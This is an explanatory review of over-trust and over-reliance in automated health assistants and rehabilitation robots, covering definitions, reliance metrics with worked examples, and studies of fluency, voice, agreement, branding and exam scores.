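# Over-trust in automated assistants in health care and rehabilitation

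## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Over-trust in an automated assistant means believing that it is more capable than it is. An assistant here is any automated system that gives health advice or assessments, such as an alert in a prescribing program, a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, a virtual exercise coach, or a robot that leads therapy sessions. Patients and clinicians who over-trust an assistant may accept its advice when it is wrong, which can harm patients.

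A woman recovering from a stroke might practise reaching movements at home in front of a tablet. Software tracks her hand through the camera and shows a green tick whenever her hand reaches the target. Her shoulder is still weak, so she leans forward from the waist, a habit her therapist would want to correct. Because the software tracks only her hand, she gets a tick for every repetition anyway. In the first week she sends the therapist videos and asks whether she is doing the exercise properly. By the third week she has stopped asking, because the ticks seem to have convinced her that she is. Even if the software measures hand position accurately, she over-trusts it when she takes a tick to mean that her whole movement is sound.

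### The vocabulary

The usual definition of over-trust comes from research on automation in general. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

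Trust can also be poorly matched to capability when its general level is about right. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for cases where large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, so that a user trusts an excellent assistant and a mediocre one almost equally. They use "low functional specificity" for cases where a user trusts the system as a whole rather than judging each function separately. The stroke patient's problem is mostly low specificity. She has good reason to trust the tablet about her hand position, but she also trusts it about her posture, which it has no information about.

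Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, apply the definition to rehabilitation, where a mistake can injure someone. They describe a person as over-trusting a robot when they accept a risk because they believe the robot can do something it cannot, as when parents let a child climb a jungle gym in a robotic exoskeleton that offers no protection against a fall. People also over-trust a device when they take too much risk because they expect it to reduce the danger, as when a patient overexerts a limb that feels repaired. The authors also worry about parents who let a robot set a child's exercise routine despite signs of distress, and who watch the treatment less closely because the robot seems to be monitoring it.

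Over-trust is an attitude, and the corresponding behaviour is over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right, and appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and said it can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. They called the neglect of useful automation "disuse", which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. An intervention that reduces misuse by making people ignore the assistant only replaces it with disuse.

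Automation bias is one route to over-reliance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a doctor might wait to see whether an alert appears instead of looking up whether two drugs interact. This can lead to commission errors, in which the user acts on wrong advice, such as withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. It can also lead to omission errors, in which the user misses something because the assistant did not flag it. The stroke patient who overlooks her own leaning makes an omission error. She would make a commission error if the tablet wrongly recommended a heavier weight and she picked it up.

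The definition doesn't cover every case of automation bias, because it attributes the error to users cutting short their search for evidence. Lyell and colleagues point to laboratory studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed to refute wrong advice, failed to take it in, and followed the advice. Counting how often users open the patient's record will therefore miss some automation bias.

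Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and writers often conflate the two. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes complacency as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable, and automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on them. The distinction is between how people monitor a system and how they make decisions with it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* makes a similar distinction. It says that clinicians with automation bias accept the machine's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, while complacency shows in the errors people miss when a system has a good record and they are busy or tired. It also notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal. A green tick that marks a case as normal is both a piece of advice and the absence of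 an alarm, so errors of commission and omission are not always easy to tell apart.

### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers often measure over-trust in an assistant by giving people a questionnaire about confidence and dependability and computing a score. Others record what people do with the assistant's advice. The two methods can give different results.

Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, users' confidence in their own skill, and the effort of using or checking the system all affect how closely reliance follows trust. A hospital doctor who thinks poorly of the prescribing alerts may still obey one late in a shift because she does not have time to look up the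 drug. She would report distrust on a questionnaire even though her prescriptions showed over-reliance.

A trust score also reflects a user's impression of the whole system, whereas reliance happens one case at a time. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A user may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them, but rely on it little, since they would have given the same answers without it.

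Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that used a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect from a measure of complacency. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to how capable the system is. One experiment can't support much more than that possibility, but it is enough to show that a high score is not in itself evidence of over-trust.

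Over-trust is trust beyond what an assistant's abilities justify, but most scales measure only the trust. A rating of six out of seven can't show whether trust is excessive unless it is compared with what the assistant can do, and the two have no common unit. Questions about perceived capability make the comparison easier. For example, respondents can estimate how many of 100 movements that a tablet marks as correct would also be passed by a therapist, and their answers can be compared directly with the true figure. Wording can still mislead. Borenstein and colleagues asked parents how far they would trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as stairs, while wearing an exoskeleton, and they acknowledge that the question is more directly about the child than about the device.

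Behaviour can also mislead about attitude. The stroke patient may have stopped writing to her therapist because her insurance ran out. Someone has to ask her what she thinks the tick means to find out whether she over-trusts the tablet, and compare the ticks she accepted with a competent judgement of the same movements to find out whether she over-relies on it.

### Counting wrong advice accepted

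For decisions that have a right answer the measurement is simple in principle. The researcher records the user's own answer, then shows the advice, then records the final answer. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used a sequence of this kind. Three rates do most of the work:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice given
- Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given
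- Harmful switch rate = initially right answers changed to wrong ÷ all initially right answers

An invented example shows what these measures detect. A clinician answers a yes-or-no question in each of 100 cases. The clinician alone is right in 70 cases, and the assistant is right in 80. In the 80 cases where the advice is right, the clinician gets 56 right alone and 72 with the advice. In the 20 cases where the advice is wrong, the clinician gets 14 right alone and 6 with the advice. Suppose the clinician never abandons an answer that the assistant shares. The 100 cases then divide as follows.

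| Clinician's own answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

The final score is 72 + 6 = 78. A hospital that audited only the total would see accuracy rise from 70% to 78%, but would not see that the advice corrected 16 answers and made 8 others wrong. The over-reliance rate is 14 in 20 (70%), the under-reliance rate is 8 in 80 (10%), and the harmful switch rate is 8 in 70 (about 11%). The clinician with the assistant scores 78, while the assistant alone would have scored 80.

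Overall accuracy hides over-reliance because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice in this example, so the clinician's response to right advice has more effect on the total. A second clinician, just as good alone, could also get 78 cases right, with 66 of the 80 where the advice is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. That clinician accepts wrong advice 40% of the time instead of 70%, and so loses only 2 answers they would have got right alone, but rejects more right advice.

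The total score also depends on how often the assistant is right, which can change when a hospital installs it for a different group of patients. Suppose its accuracy falls to 60% and the clinician still gets 90% of cases right when the advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. The score becomes 54 + 12 = 66%, which is below the 70% that the clinician manages alone. At these rates, the assistant must be right two times in three for the clinician to break even, and this threshold can't be worked out from the original score of 78% alone.

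Something similar seems to have happened in the research literature. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observe that most studies of clinical decision support show better overall performance, but that the new errors it can introduce often go unrecognised. Accuracy remains the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies reported it, while 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. Some studies count how often the final answer agrees with the advice (86 times in the example) or how often the user switches to it (24 times), but neither count shows whether the advice was correct.

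The denominators need watching too. Of the 14 wrong answers behind the 70% rate, 6 are cases in which the clinician had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. It is odd to blame the assistant for those. Many recent studies therefore leave out the cases in which user and assistant agree from the start, and report two other rates:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong answers that met right advice
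- Relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right answers that met wrong advice

In the example, these rates are 16 in 24 (67%) and 6 in 14 (43%). Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that counted the older way and ten that used the relative rates, so their results are hard to compare.

The rate of harmful switches has the same problem. When it is given as a percentage of all cases, a low figure may mean either that people resist bad advice or only that they seldom receive any. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decisions for its wrong advice in 6% of cases. In the invented example, the equivalent figure is 8%, since 8 of the 100 answers went from right to wrong. But the clinician was right and the assistant wrong in only 14 cases,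 and the clinician switched to the wrong answer in 8 of those, or 57%.

If a study doesn't record users' own answers before they see the assistant's, it can instead compare their errors with and without the assistant. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for nine fictional patients in a simulated system, with no alerts in some scenarios, correct alerts in others and incorrect alerts in the rest. In the incorrect version, the system gave no alert for a dangerous prescription and raised one for a safe prescription. Students missed the dangerous prescription (an omission error) in 49.1% of scenarios with no alerts and 77.8% of those with incorrect alerts, so the failed alerts account for only the difference of 28.7 percentage points. Commission errors rose from 7.4% to 64.3%, so almost all of them can be attributed to the false alert. Without the no-alert scenarios, the two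 effects would have looked similar in size.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The 100 cases seem to show both under-reliance and over-reliance. The clinician and assistant together scored lower than the assistant alone, so the clinician would have done better to follow it every time, which looks like under-reliance. But 14 of the 22 wrong answers that remained came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Someone trying to fix the problem could not tell from these results whether to encourage the clinician to trust the assistant more or less.

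Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed the same contradiction in published experiments. Their objection to the usual rates is that they grade a decision by how it turned out, which the user could not know at the time. They propose to ask how often a person follows the assistant, and separately whether the person follows it on the right occasions. The reliance level γ is the probability of taking the assistant's answer when it differs from one's own:

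γ = Pr(final answer = advice | advice ≠ own answer)

γ excludes cases where the clinician and the assistant agree, because those cases don't show whether the clinician followed the assistant. In the example, the two disagree in 24 + 14 = 38 cases. The clinician takes the assistant's answer in 16 + 8 = 24 of them, so γ is 24/38, or 63%.

The framework then compares the real score, B, with the scores of an ideal decision-maker who can choose only between the clinician's answer and the assistant's. The baseline R₀ is what this ideal person gets by picking one source and sticking to it, which here means always following the assistant, for 80. The benchmark R is the best score available by choosing case by case with all the evidence in view. A third figure, Rᵐ, is the best score for someone who follows the assistant exactly as often as the real clinician did but chooses the occasions ideally.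 The shortfall then splits in two:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)
- Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is how much a person loses by following advice too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss is how much they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad. Dividing each loss by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of what the ideal person could gain by using the two sources together.

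Suppose first that the evidence in each case is good enough to show who is right. The ideal decision-maker then gets every case right except the 6 in which both sources are wrong, so R is 94. This requires following the assistant in 24 of the 38 disagreements. The clinician also followed it in 24, so Rᵐ is 94 and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (94 − 78) ÷ (94 − 80), or about 1.14, which exceeds 1 because the pair scored below the baseline of 80. The clinician followed the assistant the right number of times but not always in the right cases, accepting 8 pieces of bad advice and rejecting 8 pieces of good advice. Choosing at random which 24 of the 38 disagreements to settle in the assistant's favor would have given an expected score of about 76, so the clinician's choices added roughly 2 correct decisions per 100 cases.

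A general warning to be more suspicious of the assistant would probably lead this clinician to get fewer answers right, since the assistant is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. Some sign of which advice to doubt would help. Similarly, the stroke patient doesn't need to trust the tablet less in general if she knows that the tick covers her hand and not her back.

The benchmark is the weak point, because few real cases carry enough evidence to show for certain who is right. At the other extreme, if nothing in the cases distinguished good advice from bad, the best policy would be to follow the assistant in all 38 disagreements and score 80, and a clinician who followed it in 24 would be relying on it too little. Real tasks lie somewhere between, and the right level of reliance depends on how well the evidence separates good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper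 and a lower estimate of the benchmark. The upper estimate, which gives the 94, treats the outcomes in the data as if the evidence had fully predicted them. The lower estimate groups similar cases and checks the result on held-out data.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI beat people so consistently that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from consulting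 the human answer, and no design of the advice could have made the pair much better than the AI alone. Neither task is medical, so the results show that the method can separate the two losses but give little evidence of how large each one is among clinicians.

The method has limits that matter in health care. It assumes a choice between two answers, but a doctor who would have given 10 milligrams and sees a recommendation of 20 may settle on 15. It can weight errors by the harm they do, but someone has to choose the weights. Most experiments count all errors equally, as does the invented example, where a missed haemorrhage counts the same as a needless repeat scan. Guo and colleagues add that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the assistant or oneself, and their calculation does not distinguish between the two.

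Measuring over-trust by harmful switches also assumes that users have an answer of their own. Clinicians usually have one, but the stroke patient wanted the tablet because she does not know whether her movement is correct. A therapist who rates her videos can still count the wrong ticks she accepted, but without an initial judgement from her, neither harmful switches nor the reliance level defined by Guo and colleagues can be calculated.

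## How fluent and human-like assistants come to seem more capable

People who cannot tell whether an answer is right may judge it by whether it reads well, sounds confident or comes from a name they recognise. Suppose the stroke patient notices that her calf is swollen and asks a chatbot whether she needs to see a doctor. She doesn't know enough medicine to check the reply, so she relies on these signs instead. This is sensible with people, because clear medical advice is hard to write without knowing the subject and so usually comes from someone with training. But a language model (the type of program behind most current chatbots) can write equally clear prose when the content is wrong, so clarity is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a chatbot.

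*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI and breaks the user's response into steps. A user may become sceptical of an answer, may then try to verify it, and finally either relies on it or doesn't. In ordinary cooperative conversation, people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, so they can accept a polished answer simply because nothing about it looks wrong. According to the review's table, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Most of these experiments therefore show whether people accepted the advice but only partly explain why.

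### Fluent answers to medical questions

Readers tend to assume, perhaps unconsciously, that someone who explains a thing clearly understands it. Reber and Schwarz (1999), whom Blanchard and colleagues cite, found that how easily people can read a statement affects whether they judge it to be true.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how lay readers judge medical answers from a language model. The study was published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a telemedicine site where registered doctors reply, and put them to GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians rated whether each answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). The researchers classed an answer as high-accuracy if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". They classed 56% of the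 answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Nobody told them who wrote each answer. They imagined being the patient, said whether each answer was valid, and gave the other ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Lay readers' rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
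|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The high-accuracy answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. The low-accuracy answers also scored higher than the doctors' on every measure, but only the difference in understanding was statistically significant. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three groups, so readers were about as ready to act on answers that physicians had doubted as on answers from a doctor.

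In one of the questions, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered "No" and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3 answered in one fluent sentence that the surgery might help but that nobody could guarantee it. Someone who has never heard of the condition would have little reason to prefer the doctor's answer, and might find GPT-3's more balanced.

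Some of the "low accuracy" answers, though, were doubtful or incomplete rather than wrong, because an answer with one yes and three maybes fell into this class. The four physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, and they marked the AI answers significantly lower. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect suspicion of AI, and lay readers who judged those answers about as good as the doctors' may have been less mistaken than the paper's title implies.

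The doctors' answers also set a low standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors usually contribute to such forums voluntarily, and probably meant to be useful rather than to give the best answer they could. One of the published examples, on how a footballer should tape his fingers, has several misspellings and an unclosed bracket. Trusting GPT-3 as much as a doctor's hurried forum post does not imply trusting it as much as a doctor seen in person.

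The misspellings also bear on the fluency explanation. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups of answers on a standard readability formula, and concluded that language could not account for the ratings. But the formula is based on sentence and word length, so it would not detect bad spelling or a muddled order of ideas. Readers did notice a difference, since they said they understood the AI answers better. This is consistent with the idea that ease of reading raised their trust, but does not prove it, because the answers also differed in content. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give readers the same wrong advice in rough and polished versions.

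In another of their experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right between 50% and 53% of the time, which is close to chance, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right (roughly 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5). A patient who thinks she would notice if a reply came from a machine is probably mistaken, at least for a short answer to a single question.

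Blanchard and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others as evidence that fluent conversation suppresses scepticism. In the experiment, which had 900 participants, GPT-4 persuaded people on political topics more effectively than human debaters did. But GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents in that comparison, so tailored arguments may explain the result as well as fluent ones.

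### Assured tone and length

Many people hedge when they aren't sure, so a person's confidence carries some information. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a large British trial of chatbots for medical advice and read 30 of the conversations closely. Two of the users seemed to have based their decisions partly on treating the chatbot as human-like, and one explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they do show someone inferring reliability from confidence, which ratings alone cannot show.

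A confident tone misleads only if it is unrelated to accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and invented answers can sound equally confident and coherent, and they cite experiments by Steyvers and others (2025) that found a systematic gap between language models' knowledge and users' beliefs about it. A cautious tone can also mislead, as the emphysema answer shows. "It is possible" and "not guaranteed" sound like an expert's caution, and a lay reader can't tell whether a hedge reflects real medical uncertainty or a lack of knowledge.

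Longer answers may seem more thorough, but there is little evidence on this point. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44, and the low-accuracy AI answers 40, and these differences could be due to chance. Length therefore can't be why readers preferred the AI. However, the researchers did not deliberately vary length, and all the answers were short. Current chatbots often write several hundred words, which may include an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

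### A human voice or body

An assistant that talks or moves like a person may seem to understand like one. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, summarise research in which people spoke to robots as if the robots understood them, felt sorry for robots that were punished, and thought robots were more intelligent when they had gestures and moving eyes. Other researchers have proposed leaving out human-like features to reduce over-trust, but this would help only if those features change what people do with the advice.

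Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested this for voices. Their 81 participants each worked through eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each, they chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to a spoken recommendation and chose again. One voice was warm and expressive, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", and the other was flat and slightly slowed. The researchers scripted the recommendations in advance and kept the wording and loudness the same for both voices. Every participant heard both.

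The human-like voice made no significant difference to whether participants revised their diagnosis, how their confidence changed or how long they took. Participants rated it as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

This null result is firmer for confidence than for changes of diagnosis. The difference in confidence between the voices probably lies between −0.33 and +0.24 points, which is small compared with the one-point effect of whether the advice agreed with the participant. For changes of diagnosis, the estimate is too imprecise to exclude even a large difference, because hardly anyone changed their mind after the assistant had agreed with them. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, so a voice that people might mistake for a nurse's could have more effect.

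Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a robot's social manner. They showed 176 people a video, filmed from the user's point of view, in which a home healthcare robot says at 4 p.m. that it is time for the user's medication, which the user remembers being due at 5 p.m. In some versions the robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured, and in others it gave only the necessary information. The versions also differed in whether the robot used system records to explain itself. Participants said what they would do in the user's place.

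Of the 176 people, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten gave another answer. Excluding those ten, 68% chose the robot's time. The share was 74% (62 of 84) with the sociable robot and 62% (51 of 82) with the plain one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two robots' ratings for competence and reliability also barely differed. But with groups of this size, the results are compatible with anything from no effect to a difference of about 25 percentage points, so sociability could still have a moderate effect.

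Wang and colleagues interpret the overall preference for the robot as a tendency towards over-trust. But they never say which time was correct, and it may be reasonable to trust a device that keeps a schedule over one's own memory. The participants also had no memory of their own to rely on, because the remembered time belonged to a fictional user. Of the 35 people who blamed the robot for the discrepancy, 16 had still chosen its time. This may be less worrying than it looks, because the questionnaire asked for the decision before the possible reasons, so some of the 16 may have suspected the robot only after choosing.

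The evidence on human-likeness conflicts, partly because studies measured different things. According to a survey cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, human-like voices usually get better ratings for likeability and often for trust, but their effects on persuasion are inconsistent. Results on behaviour also differ. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Dubiel and others in which the quality of a synthetic voice influenced people's choices although the options stayed the same. But Blanchard and colleagues list a 2025 experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which a chatbot's politeness made people less susceptible to its invented answers in a difficult quiz.

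The two health experiments also did not test the largest contrast, between a talking assistant and plain text on a screen. Everyone in the robot study saw the same robot with the same face, and everyone in the voice study heard speech. Physical presence may matter too. Ullrich and colleagues describe a simulated fire in a real building, in which people followed an evacuation robot even after watching it fail. In earlier virtual versions, people had not followed the faulty robot. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that feeling in actual danger made the difference. The robot's presence in the corridor could also explain it, and a video like the one Wang and colleagues used would not capture either effect.

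### Agreement with the user's first guess

If the stroke patient already suspects a pulled muscle and the chatbot suggests the same, she may take the agreement as a sign that the chatbot is competent. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a mock AI recommendation. Participants rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis.

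The voice experiment also tested the effect of agreement. The assistant confirmed each participant's choice in four of the eight cases and contradicted it in the other four. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where it contradicted them and in 1.2% where it agreed. Agreement raised their average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, while contradiction lowered it only from 4.42 to 4.34. They took an average of 2.7 seconds to decide after agreement and 6.0 seconds after contradiction.

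Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that people showed confirmation bias, giving more weight to advice that fitted what they already believed. Their main evidence is the lopsided confidence scores, which are hard to interpret. After a contradiction, 148 of the 324 answers switched to the assistant's diagnosis, and the second confidence rating then referred to the new diagnosis. Those people had lost enough confidence in their first choice to drop it, yet they count in the average as slightly more confident than before (+0.24). Among the 176 answers that stayed the same, confidence fell by 0.36. The researchers found a similar gap between agreement and contradiction when they analysed only unchanged answers, but this excludes the people whom the contradiction had affected most.

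The clearer finding is that people were easily moved in both directions. Almost half the time (45.7%), they abandoned their own diagnosis because of two or three spoken sentences from an assistant with no known record. The researchers, who are not clinicians, didn't score any option as correct, so this figure measures influence rather than over-reliance. Switching may have been reasonable for someone guessing among three plausible options with nothing at stake. Most participants were under 35, and many came from the researchers' own circles, so older patients might respond differently.

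Confirmation can also do harm when the user and the assistant make the same mistake, but the relative measures of reliance leave those cases out. Someone whose confidence in a wrong guess has just risen by a point is less likely to seek a second opinion. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call this false confirmation, a term they take from a study by Rosbach and others in which pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's flawed estimate, it reinforced the error.

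A chatbot's agreement with a user may not be independent, because the user's guess can shape the reply. Bean and colleagues saw several people ask closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could usefully answer. In two other conversations, the chatbot's reply focused on a single term in the user's message that wasn't central to the case. If a patient asks only whether a pulled muscle can make a calf swell, the chatbot can correctly answer yes, but she may take this as a diagnosis.

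### The name of a hospital or company

A patient who finds a chatbot on her hospital's website may reasonably suppose that someone at the hospital has checked it. There is little direct evidence on whether a familiar name makes people accept more wrong advice. Blanchard and colleagues set out to review research on assistants that organisations offer as their own, but found few studies of them. They say a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge an answer, but they describe the effect as understudied, and most of the experiments in their review involve unbranded systems.

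Blanchard and colleagues argue that an organisation that puts a disclaimer on its chatbot usually also promotes the chatbot as reliable, which invites users to treat its answers as already checked. They mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case about misleading information from an airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the company responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The decision supports the customer's assumption that a company is responsible for what appears under its name. A patient could easily mistake that responsibility for evidence that the company has tested the chatbot.

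The closest experimental evidence comes from a third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, who told each of 100 people at the outset that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the true source. The labels had little effect overall. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more under the "doctor" label than under the other two, but the label did not significantly increase trust in low-accuracy answers. With only about 33 people per label, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. "Doctor" is also a profession rather than an institution, and the name of a hospital that has treated someone for years might affect trust more.

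Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot during a four-week holiday, and gave some of them other users' reports or a demonstration of the robot's skill. This information had only a small, brief effect on trust compared with the participants' own daily experience of the robot. Reputation may therefore matter most at the first encounter, before the user has any experience with the assistant. Many people consult a health assistant only once about a given problem, so the first encounter may be the only one.

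### Why test scores mislead

A high score on a medical exam can make an assistant seem better at dealing with patients than it is. The score looks like much stronger evidence than the assistant's tone or logo because it measures accuracy directly. Bean and colleagues note that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But exam questions supply the relevant facts, so a model can score well without being good at drawing them out of someone. Passing is a good sign in people because a newly qualified doctor has also learned to interview patients and notice what they leave out.

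Bean and colleagues tested how well people assess medical scenarios with and without a language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly be responsible. The study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group.

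When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

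The models mentioned no relevant condition in 26.8% to 34.3% of their conversations with users, depending on the model. Users often left out facts that the model needed. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. These participants had a written scenario in front of them, whereas the stroke patient would first have to realise that her slight breathlessness is related to her calf.

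An even larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users included 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. Part of the drop occurred because a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition. But users also discarded correct suggestions and kept wrong ones, so under-reliance and over-reliance occurred together.

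The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got a suggestion to lie down in a dark room. A patient who received the first reply would have good reason to think well of the chatbot, and no way of knowing that a very similar description could get the wrong advice.

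Medical exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. A health service that chose the model with the best exam score would not necessarily have chosen the one that served its patients best.

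Simulated patients, which some developers use in place of real ones, predicted real users' results only a little better. When a second language model played the patient, it chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. Its results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, it succeeded in all ten attempts or in none. Its results for the course of action were weakly related to those of real users, and its results for the conditions were not related at all. One possible reason is that the model describes the scenario in an orderly way, while a real person forgets things or asks about something else.

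The trial used invented cases and models from 2024, so its exact percentages won't apply to people who are actually ill or to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would do better with them.

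## How a good record leads users to stop checking

People who use an assistant every day can judge it by how often it has been right, which is better evidence than its tone or its exam scores. But a good record also gives them less reason to check, because most checks take time and change nothing. Users then check less often or less carefully, and may miss a rare error. The stroke patient stopped sending videos to her therapist after two weeks of green ticks.

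Users may stop checking an assistant with a good record because most checks find no errors, not because they are lazy. But they see the time they save every day and seldom see the errors they miss, since an unnoticed error looks the same as correct advice.

A more accurate assistant also gives its users less practice in spotting errors. Suppose a nurse handles 20 cases a day with an assistant and needs one minute to check each piece of advice. If the assistant is wrong in one case in 5, she finds about one error for every five minutes of checking. After 20 working days she has met about 80 errors, which is enough to learn what they look like. If the assistant is wrong in only one case in 100, finding an error takes about 100 minutes of checking, and she meets only about 4 in the same period.

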